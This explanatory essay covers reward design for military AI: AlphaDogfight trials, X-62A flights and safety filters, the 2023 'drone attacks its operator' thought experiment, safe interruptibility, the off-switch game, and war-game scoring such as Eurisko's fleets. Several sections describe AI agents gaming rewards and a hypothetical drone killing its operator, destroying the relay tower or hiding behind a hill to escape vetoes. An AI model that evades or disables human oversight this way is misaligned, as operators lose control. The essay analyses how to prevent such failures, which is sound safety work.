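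Nobody had given the agents the safety rules they broke, in the reward or anywhere else, and Banger's aircraft broke them too. The rules are for training flights and would not apply in real combat. The agents did what the score rewarded, which may have been what the designers wanted for a fight to the death. Banger said that in combat against a single enemy he would love an autonomous aircraft to take such a shot.

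The omission matters more for interpreting the 5–0 result. Banger argued that following the training rules builds habits. He said he might be uncomfortable flying into a position where he could hit something, and that the AI would exploit this. The contest therefore tested a pilot with years of practice at keeping his distance in a game that most rewarded getting close. The same scoring would also be an incomplete goal for an agent that has to practise against people in real aircraft.

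The agents also had an advantage in information, because the simulator gave them their opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without any sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. At a distance of 3,000 feet, one degree corresponds to about 52 feet, so an agent that misjudged the opponent's position by 60 feet to one side could aim exactly where it thought the opponent was and do no damage. Banger had a virtual-reality headset with a marker showing where the opponent was. Some conditions favoured him, since he was spared the physical strain of hard turns and could adapt between fights, while the agents could not learn during the event.

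### Lockheed's shaped rewards

An untrained agent almost never holds another aircraft inside a two-degree cone, so damage alone would give it very little to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore wrote shaped rewards, with advice from fighter pilots. It trained three separate low-level policies, each of which could fly the whole fight in its own style:

- The control zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there.
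- The aggressive shooter prefers close shots, which do more damage but leave it more exposed.
- The conservative shooter values shots at most distances equally and works harder to avoid being hit.

A fourth network, the policy selector, chooses which of the three should fly, ten times per second.

Two angles describe the geometry. The track angle, θ, is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, so it is 0 when the agent points straight at its target. The adverse angle, φ, is measured from the opponent's tail, so it is 0 when the agent is directly behind. At each step, both shooters receive a penalty for pointing away from the opponent:

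pointing reward = −(θ / 180)^(4/9)

The exponent makes small corrections near the target worth more. Turning from 90 degrees to 45 reduces the penalty by 0.20, and turning from 10 degrees to 1 reduces it by 0.18. Without the exponent, the first turn would reduce the penalty five times as much as the second. Because φ does not appear in this formula, the shooters learned to attack from any side, including head-on.

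The control zone policy has a different term, which depends on both angles. Written with S for a smooth switch that goes from 0 behind the opponent to 1 in front of it, the formula is

position reward = (θ/180 − 2) × S − θ/180 + 1

This reward is 1 − θ/180 when the agent is well behind the opponent, reaching its maximum of 1 when the agent points straight at it. When the agent is well in front, the reward is −1 wherever the agent points. The policy also gets rewards for approaching from behind and a penalty for coming too close, which is meant to stop it from overshooting.

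All the policies have a penalty of up to 4 points for flying low, which starts to bite at about 1,300 feet, safely above the hard deck. They also gain points for holding the opponent in the cone and lose points when the opponent does the same to them. Below are the gun rewards per step for a perfectly aimed shot, calculated from the published formulas, next to the official damage:

| Distance (feet) | Official damage per second | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter | Policy selector |
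|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 1.00 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The columns use different units, so only their trends can be compared. As the distance falls from 1,000 feet to 500, the official damage rises to its maximum while each of Lockheed's gun rewards falls almost to zero. An agent trained on these rewards has little incentive to keep shooting inside 800 feet, which is roughly where Lockheed's agent broke off in the final.

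Pope and colleagues give a different explanation. Training fights often ended soon after the first shot, so they multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting and being shot at. This made a single exchange of fire less decisive and a good position for the next one more valuable. The agent also could not see its opponent's remaining health. The team concluded that it had "inadvertently" trained the agent to give away near victories. This resembles the CoinRun problem, in which a habit that worked in training fails under new conditions. Both causes could have contributed. The published formulas may also differ from the code, since the signs in two of them contradict the accompanying text.

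Shaping still seems to have helped overall. In tests against three opponents, a selector trained on the gun rewards alone had 91 more wins than losses in 300 fights. Two later selectors, which used the same low-level policies but were also trained with the pointing and altitude terms, scored 119 and 126 on the same measure. Their starting positions in training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shaping. The agent that Lockheed entered in the contest scored 134.

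### Unintended behaviour in simulated combat

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is prone to encouraging behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. They add that it can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They preferred to train their own agents through self-play, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself, and a curriculum that starts with easier tasks and gradually approaches the real one.

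Lockheed's position reward shows how the problem could arise. As with the boat in the lagoon, a small reward that continues indefinitely can be worth more than a larger one that ends. The control zone policy earns about 1 point per step for following an opponent from behind without shooting. Shooting from there earns about 4 points per step, but a kill ends the fight and the rewards, and the formulas contain no bonus for winning. With Lockheed's discount factor of 0.99, following forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If a kill takes 10 steps of shooting, or a fifth of a second, it is worth about 38 points. Shooting becomes the better choice only if the kill takes at least 29 steps.

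Pope and colleagues don't report that their agent did this, and the policy selector's reward doesn't depend on position, which removes the incentive at the top level. The problem seems to be familiar elsewhere. In *ACE*, a master's thesis on learned dogfighting, Greco warns that poorly structured rewards can lead to "safe orbiting or indecisive chasing" instead of a decisive attack.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a reward by training agents to escape from enemy aircraft in a two-dimensional simulation. The basic reward contained only penalties, including 2 points for being destroyed and 5 for leaving the area. One version added a bonus of 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy. Twenty such steps offset the penalty for being destroyed, and an episode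 could last 300 steps. Agents with this bonus survived for slightly less time than agents with penalties alone. When the bonus also required high speed, they flew out of the area more often and lost more fights.

The same researchers also had to decide how heavily to penalize friendly fire. Under their basic reward, an agent lost 2 points for destroying an aircraft on its own side. Taking another 2 points from the victim reduced these incidents, but the agents became more cautious and more fights ended in draws. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the original reward because agents trained with it won more often. That choice is defensible in a simulation meant to explore tactics, where nobody dies, but a real air force should not compare win rates to decide how heavily to penalize shooting down a colleague.

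### From the simulator to the X-62A

The trials prepared for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to fly learned pilots in real aircraft. One of Lockheed's problems showed that such a pilot can be fragile even in simulation. The same network, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions per simulated second, these differences built up until some wins turned into losses. The team fixed this by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places.

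In December 2022 agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. They used simulated weapons against simulated opponents, and a safety pilot on board could take over. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, without saying what they were.

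The first dogfights against F-16s with human pilots followed in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* confirms that the agents had learned from rewards over billions of simulations. It also describes a clear case of an incomplete goal. The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so a turn that would have damaged a real aircraft carried no penalty. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights began. Unlike the 500-foot rule, these limits apply in war as well as in training, so nobody could have wanted the agents to ignore them.

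The team then increased the risk gradually, with the X-62A first flying defensively, then attacking, and eventually attacking nose to nose. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the training limit, and the AlphaDogfight rule would have given a reward of only 0.4 per second there. The live flights therefore stayed well away from the range at which Falco had excelled.

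The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Breaking Defense, citing a DARPA video, also reports that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. This is a good record for a first attempt, but a short one. Kohler counts 21 test flights in the campaign, and if one flight in ten needed an intervention, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none in 21 flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, so the flights did not all test the same version of the AI pilot. The results of the dogfights are classified, so the public evidence shows that AI pilots could fly these engagements safely under supervision, but not how well they fought.

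### Limits outside the reward

An agent may accept a penalty in order to earn a larger reward. At 1,200 feet, Lockheed's policy selector loses about 4 points per step for flying low but can gain 5 for a good shot, so it can make a net gain by staying there to shoot. A larger penalty would change this tradeoff, but someone would have to choose a size that works in every situation.

An alternative is to put the limit in separate software that checks each command before it reaches the aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built such a filter for the X-62A. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. Many times during a flight it predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and calculates a margin. For a minimum altitude, this is roughly

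margin = lowest altitude during the predicted recovery − minimum altitude

Suppose the minimum altitude is 5,000 feet and the aircraft is diving through 8,000. If levelling out now would take it down to 6,500 feet, the margin is 1,500 feet and the filter does not change the pilot's commands. A moment later the aircraft is at 7,200 feet and would drop to 5,300 before recovering, so the margin is only 300 feet. As the margin shrinks, the filter mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, and at zero it replaces the pilot's command completely. This is less abrupt than older systems, which take over all at once, and it lets the pilot keep flying close to the minimum altitude.

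In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, location and g-force, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, where the filter prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside its permitted area. A neural network could be harder to contain than a human pilot if it trains with the filter running, because it may come to rely on the filter or constantly fly at the limits it enforces.

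The filter's main advantage over a penalty is that it does not depend on a correct reward. But it enforces only the limits someone has specified. An altitude filter would not have made up for the missing structural limits, and no filter of this kind can be used to determine whether the aircraft ahead is an enemy.

### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Developers added the missing safety rules before they stopped giving agents perfect information. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A's AI work did not yet include real-world sensors, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. In April 2026, an agent from Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to find its targets, and made 27 autonomous intercepts of real aircraft in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled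 Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). An intercept is simpler than a dogfight because the agent has to reach the target but not outfight it. Unlike Falco, though, this agent had to work from what a sensor could detect.

AI pilots have also flown other aircraft. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, on a Gripen E fighter. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The Air Force has converted a group of F-16s this way. The X-62A's operators planned three research scenarios for further tests in 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) (Ukrainian for "American AI fighter being prepared for new tests").

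The 2026 flights are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the 2023 dogfights, because neither D'Urso nor DARPA says how the developers trained the agents, and "AI agent" can describe a program built in several other ways. Reinforcement learning is confirmed for Falco, for Lockheed's agent in the trials and for the agents in the X-62A's first dogfights.

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the converted F-16s to test combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Besides holding a cone on a target, a score for that kind of fight has to put a value on missiles saved, sensor contacts that may not be hostile, and the survival of each aircraft on the agent's side.

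## The drone that attacked its operator: a thought experiment examined

The trained AI pilots that DARPA tested in real aircraft flew with a person on board who could switch them off. In June 2023, a story spread around the world about a drone that attacked the person who could stop it.

The story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on future air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test there. Robinson and Bridgewater reported his talk in the society's own account, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In his description, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator withheld permission, it killed the operator.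 The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

News outlets reported this as a real simulation. The society added a correction to its website on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation*. In the correction, which Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* prints in full, the society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reports that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson,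 also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

Stefanek suggested that reporters had taken the comments out of context, but a slip by Hamilton better explains his quoted words, "We were training it in simulation". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …* notes that press officers at headquarters may not know about every obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. But Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* points out that the only source for the simulation has withdrawn the claim. Nobody has produced other evidence, so the story doesn't belong with the boat race as an example of reward hacking. It is still worth asking whether such a reward would lead to such behaviour.

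### Forty points for silencing the operator

Suppose that a mission has ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and that the operator vetoes four of the strikes. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, and one that destroys all ten sites earns 100. Any way of stopping the vetoes from taking effect is therefore worth 40 points. The table shows what happens as the designers add penalties of 50 points:

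| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for harming the operator | Penalty for destroying the tower as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator, strike all ten | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroy the tower, strike all ten | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Fly behind a hill that blocks the radio, strike all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Any penalty above 40 makes killing the operator worse than obeying. But each penalty removes only one option, and the other ways of losing contact are still worth 100. The designers have to think of all of them, because training could find any they miss. The hill example is plausible, since the StarCraft agents that ran out of their control area did something similar.

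A penalty for losing contact by any means would cover more cases. However, it would also punish the drone when the enemy jams its radio, and it would not cover a drone that fires before the operator has had time to answer.

It is better to remove the 40 points the drone gains by ignoring vetoes. If it loses 10 points for a vetoed strike instead of earning 10, a drone that ignores the vetoes gets only 60 − 40 = 20. But it can still earn 100 by silencing the operator in advance, because then no strike is vetoed. The score therefore has to depend on permission, with 10 points for a strike that the operator has approved and −10 for any other. A drone that cuts contact at the start then can't earn any points, while one that obeys earns 60. However, if the drone could make the four forbidden sites look like urgent threats, the operator might approve all ten strikes and the drone would earn 100.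 The simulated robot hand similarly earned its reward by only seeming to grasp an object.

### What the story takes for granted

In Hamilton's story, the drone still scores for strikes the operator vetoed, but that alone would not make it attack the operator. If it could fire despite a veto, it could just ignore the operator, and if it needed approval before every shot, it could not score at all once the operator was dead. A commenter on the Boing Boing forum made this last point in *Even better might be to stop every solution to problems from defaulting to "Kill those guys."*. The story works only if a veto stops the drone from firing but it can fire when the operator says nothing. Robinson and Bridgewater's phrase "final go/no go" suggests instead that the drone had to wait for permission.

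One practical reason to let a drone fire without an answer from its operator is that an enemy can jam its radio. Robinson and Bridgewater quote another speaker at the conference, Charlie Lynn of the UK defence ministry's office for countering drones, who said that potential adversaries were moving towards drones that operate autonomously and transmit no signals. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, so some drones may now have no operator.

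The operator must also be part of the simulated world. If the simulator contains only a drone, some missile sites and a stream of yes and no signals, the drone has no operator to attack. Somebody would have to give the operator a location, allow missiles to hit the operator, and program the vetoes to stop after a hit.

Finally, a drone that learns only from its own experience has to try the attack during training before it can learn to repeat it. If an untrained drone hits the operator by accident in one run out of 10,000, a million runs will include about 100 accidents. Each can raise the score by up to 40 points, and a learning rule that strengthens whatever preceded a high reward may reinforce the attack. The drone doesn't need to understand that the operator is in its way, although Hamilton spoke of the system "realizing" this. A system that plans ahead, or that was trained on text about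 operators and radio towers, could work out the attack without having tried it.

### Would competent designers build it?

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled …* (2023) that the drone's attack on its operator "couldn't have happened" as described, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. The War Zone asked why the designers would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks, for instance with a geofence.

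Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, had a different reason for doubt. He told DefenseScoop that learning agents often find hacks in their rewards, but that this rarely involves a higher understanding that leads them to turn on their controllers. One of his favourite examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

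The critics are right about the story as Hamilton told it. Blocking an action is safer than penalizing it, because an agent may still accept a penalty if the action earns enough points. But a geofence, like the altitude filter on the X-62A, enforces only the limits someone has specified. It would protect the operator and do nothing about the hill. Scharre's example also resembles the drone story, because pausing the game and destroying the tower both prevent an event that would reduce the agent's reward. An agent can find either tactic by chance, without understanding it.

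Competent designers guard against the dangers they think of, and few would now forget the operator, but they still overlook less obvious things, such as the structural limits missing from the X-62A agents' simulations. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) gives an example from conventional software. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, apparently because some of the code could not handle the change of date.

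Wood thinks testing exists to find such faults. A drone that fired on its operator in a test would fail the Pentagon's review, and its developers would have to fix it. Wood also warns that public outrage at every failure would encourage developers to hide them. Wood's reasoning is a good argument for running the experiment that Hamilton only imagined. But tests could miss a fault that appears later, because a drone that always had good radio contact in testing would have had no chance to use the hill.

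Designers might also deliberately choose a similar reward, because armed forces value initiative. Forever Wars compares the attack on the tower to disrupting enemy signals before a bombing raid, and argues that fighter pilots would recognise and value the instinct to get round an obstacle. Wood cites a proposal by two writers at the US Army War College to test autonomous weapons for "disciplined initiative", the ability to alter their orders to serve a greater aim. A reward for getting round obstacles applies equally to an enemy jammer and a friendly veto unless designers specify the difference.

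### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A designer could also change how the drone learns, so that being stopped doesn't teach it to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), worked out when this is possible. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot gets no reward for an interrupted trip, the average reward for outdoor work is 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the designers wanted the boxes carried in.

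Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent does this can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target:

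- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest estimate for any action in the next state
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the drone can approach a site and then strike it for 10 points, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the operator makes the drone turn away from half of its approaches, for no points. Sarsa averages over what happened after each approach, so it values an approach at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Disabling the radio first takes an extra step but makes the strike certain, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and Sarsa learns to disable the radio. Q-learning counts the best next action even when the operator prevented it, so it values an approach at 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 8.1 for disabling the radio first.

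Sarsa becomes safe with a small change. After an interruption, it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

The proofs for both algorithms require demanding conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and it must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible once a missile has destroyed something. (Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result without this last condition, but only for an idealised agent that no computer could run.) Interruptions must also sometimes fail during learning, because otherwise the agent might never learn what would have happened without them. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the share that fails after t steps is c / ln t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, about 7% of the operator's commands would still fail after a million steps, which is harmless in a simulator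 but unacceptable in an armed aircraft.

The result also depends on where the veto takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong have the interruption replace the agent's action, so the learning rule records that the drone turned away. If the drone fires and a separate safety lock stops the missile, the rule records a failed strike. Q-learning then assigns an approach a value of 4.5, because only half the recorded strikes succeed, and the drone learns to disable the radio, as it did under Sarsa.

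According to Leike and colleagues, unmodified policy gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method of this kind has an easy fix. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together, as drones in a formation might.

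Even when the conditions hold, the drone learns nothing from a veto. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that interruptions have nothing to do with the task, like those caused by rain in the warehouse example. But Hamilton's drone has a faulty reward, and the vetoes are the only sign of it. A safely interruptible version would not attack the operator or the tower, but it would still try to destroy the same four sites on every mission and depend on the operator to stop it each time.

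### Doubt as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the veto as information about the goal. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows what the action is worth, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

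Suppose the drone estimates a 60% chance that a strike is worth 10 points to the operator and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because civilians are nearby. Striking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the drone waits, an operator who makes no mistakes will allow the good strikes and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The advantage of waiting depends on the link between the operator's decision and the value of the strike. If shutdowns came at random half the time, like lightning, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the drone would do better to disable the switch. Operators also make mistakes. The last column of this table assumes that the operator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time:

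| Drone's confidence that the strike is right | Act at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Wait for an operator who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the operator is perfect, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the drone has any doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. With a fallible operator, the drone in this example should wait only if the operator's error rate is lower than the drone's own chance of being wrong. Hamilton's drone is in the bottom row. Its reward gives every site 10 points with certainty, so the drone can only treat a veto as a mistake.

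Deferring to a human isn't always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident drone would wrongly calculate that its operator was as unreliable as the toddler. A drone whose confidence rose from 60% to 95% over many missions would stop waiting for the operator in the last column, whether or not its confidence was justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume in their model that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, which is doubtful for an operator with seconds to decide on a strike.

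Making the drone doubt everything would not solve this, because it would be of little use. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Later papers have refined the game, but the outcome still depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a game in which only the human knows the value of the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows them to be irrational.

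Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the drone could tell for certain whether a strike was right by looking closer with its own camera, it could disable the switch, look, and then decide. This would earn an average of 6 points, compared with 5 for waiting for the operator who is wrong 10% of the time.

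The game also assumes a robot that already aims at what the human wants, and training on 10 points per site doesn't produce one. Inverse reward design is one attempt to make the robot uncertain about its goal, by treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer meant. But the drone would still need to assign some probability to a missile site being worth leaving alone.

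## War games and command decisions: choosing a score for a war

A score for a commander would have to cover a whole war, rather than the single mission a drone's score has to cover. Norbert Wiener was thinking partly of nuclear war when he warned against giving a machine the wrong purpose. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered what might happen if learning machines controlled the button in a "push-button war".

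A learning machine needs experience, but it cannot get it from real nuclear wars. Fighting enough of them to learn from would probably kill everyone, and weapons change so quickly that the lessons would be out of date. The designers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, as officers already train. If the game's rules for deciding who wins differ from what the country wants, Wiener argued, the machine is likely to find a policy that achieves "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its own survival.

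This argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile or even very intelligent. Its weakest point is the word "likely", because leaving something out of a score does not always lead to disaster, as the simple model with a fixed budget showed.

Wiener's other concern was speed. By 1960 a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. People can stop such a machine in time only if they understand what it is doing, and they may not understand until long after it has finished. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can switch it off at any time, but goes bankrupt before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

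### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

In 1981 a computer program called Eurisko won a national tournament for a war game that was part of Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each player designed a fleet of warships under a long set of rules and a budget of a trillion credits, and players then fought the battles with dice. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, had it design fleets and test them against each other in simulated combat. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet* quotes an account by the writer Eric Drexler, in which the other contestants laughed at Eurisko's fleet and then lost to it.

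Many rivals had built a few huge battleships. Lenat entered 96 ships, and *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* (collins355) lists 75 of them as identical armoured missile ships. These 75 cost about 13 billion credits each, which used nearly the whole budget. Their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which *Hobby Pages* (2025) describes as cheap to build.

This worked because of the rules. Housman (1982), who ran tournament play, complained in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of rule changes, that missiles weighed nothing and launchers could reload without limit. The largest guns lost their power too quickly under fire to justify their price. Some games had passed 400 turns without a result. A real navy has to carry its ammunition, so a fleet designed around these rules would be a poor guide to building a real one.

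A player could notice this without a computer. *Hobby Pages* reports that the runner-up in 1981 had also brought many small, heavily armoured ships and would have beaten all the conventional fleets.

The sponsors changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again. *Hobby Pages* describes the second fleet as almost the opposite of the first, fast and unarmoured, though again numerous. Its best-known tactic was to destroy its own damaged ships, because a crippled ship slowed the rest of the fleet. Traveller players have since questioned the story because the published rules did not cover scuttling. Such a rule could have come from Housman's draft, which would have let players abandon damaged ships. According to a comment in the draft, only ships still in the fight would affect the fleet's agility.

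The draft also proposed deciding winners by the value of what each side had lost. Each crew member lost on a ship that could still function would count as a loss of 1 million credits. The 131 people aboard one of the 1981 missile ships would therefore have been worth about 1% as much as the ship.

Eurisko won within the rules, as a tournament player is supposed to. The organisers evidently wanted something more, perhaps realistic battles. They changed the rules once, but that did not achieve it, and they asked Lenat not to take part in 1983.

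Eurisko searched for good designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than reinforcement learning. It could also invent and revise those heuristics. The lesson still applies to reinforcement learning, because both methods keep whatever does well by the stated rules and have no separate information about the rules' purpose, so a reinforcement learning agent would have had just as much reason to use weightless missiles.

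### What a city is worth in soldiers

Military researchers now train reinforcement learning agents on war games directly. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation by a US Marine Corps officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, used a simple ground-combat simulation called Atlatl. Blue and Red units move over a board of hexagons, some of which are cities. Blue's score is

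(Blue's city points + damage Blue inflicts) − (Red's city points + damage Red inflicts)

The cities on the map are worth a total of 24 points per phase, and each city's points go to the side that controls it. Each unit starts with a strength of 100, and each point of damage to it gives the enemy one point. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the game and its remaining strength is added to the enemy's score, so each lost unit gives the enemy exactly 100 points.

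This rule fixes how many soldiers a city is worth. On a map with one city, capturing it from Red gives Blue 24 points per phase and takes 24 from Red, a swing of 48. Sacrificing a whole unit to take the city therefore yields a net gain for Blue once it has held the city for three phases. In a real campaign, whether the city is worth that many soldiers depends on why the army is there.

The rule also lets a side keep control of a city after its troops leave, until an enemy unit enters. If the enemy is far away, an agent could drive through an undefended city and collect points for it without leaving troops there. This simplification is sensible in a small game, but an army that learned to treat occupation this way would have trouble keeping the cities it took.

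Black's agents did better when they saw nearby hexagons in detail and distant ones only in summary. Using reinforcement learning for the high-level decisions and fixed scripts for the low-level ones also improved performance. A full hierarchy of learning agents, arranged like a military chain of command, did not improve performance in its first tests. According to *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), no AI agent had by then been shown to outperform humans at war games in general.

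The choice of opponent matters as much as the score. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a companion paper, trained each model for 10 million steps against one scripted opponent. As Black describes it, the script attacks when its side is at least as strong as the enemy and otherwise heads for the nearest city. An agent could learn that a small early advantage makes this opponent stop attacking. It would not learn from such training that this lesson is useless against a commander who counterattacks when weak. The same kind of problem arose in CoinRun, where the coin was always in the same place.

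*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes a different scoring rule. On one map, the attacking side gets 10 points for each unit that crosses a dry river bed and loses 10 for each that retreats. It also gets 10 for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each of its own. Without the penalty for retreat, the agent could collect points by crossing back and forth, much as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles. But a unit that crosses and is destroyed scores 0, the same as one that never moved. One that also destroys an enemy unit before it is lost scores 10, so an agent trained on this rule should learn to accept one-for-one losses on the far bank.

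On a second map, the researchers wanted the agent to defend, so they left out the points for crossing. They had to decide beforehand what kind of battle the agent would fight. In a war, that decision is much of a commander's job, and it can change from one week to the next.

None of this shows that the agents learned something their designers did not want, but related work gives more direct warnings. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study of air mission planning, found that reward functions can drastically change an agent's behaviour, often unexpectedly. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks under five different rewards and graded them all on a separate score. The agents' rewards correlated poorly with that score, so a team watching only the reward could not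 have relied on it to tell which agents defended well.

### Why a war resists scoring

Chess and war both lack a complete theory, as Wiener noted, but chess players agree on who has won. Whether a war has been won depends on its political aim. A government might fight to reassure an ally, and could succeed by holding a hill of no military value or fail by destroying the ally's main port while defending it. Leaders may disagree about the aim, keep it vague on purpose or change it during the war. A programmer who writes a score for the war decides for them what the aim is.

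Many of the important effects also come late. If each step of a simulation is one day and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a consequence a year away counts for 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, of its full value. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to 69%, but a consequence ten years away, such as an insurgency among the children of the dead, still counts for only about 2.6%. Removing the discount would not help much, because the simulation would then have to predict the politics of the next decade, and the learning algorithm would have to determine which of thousands of decisions caused each outcome.

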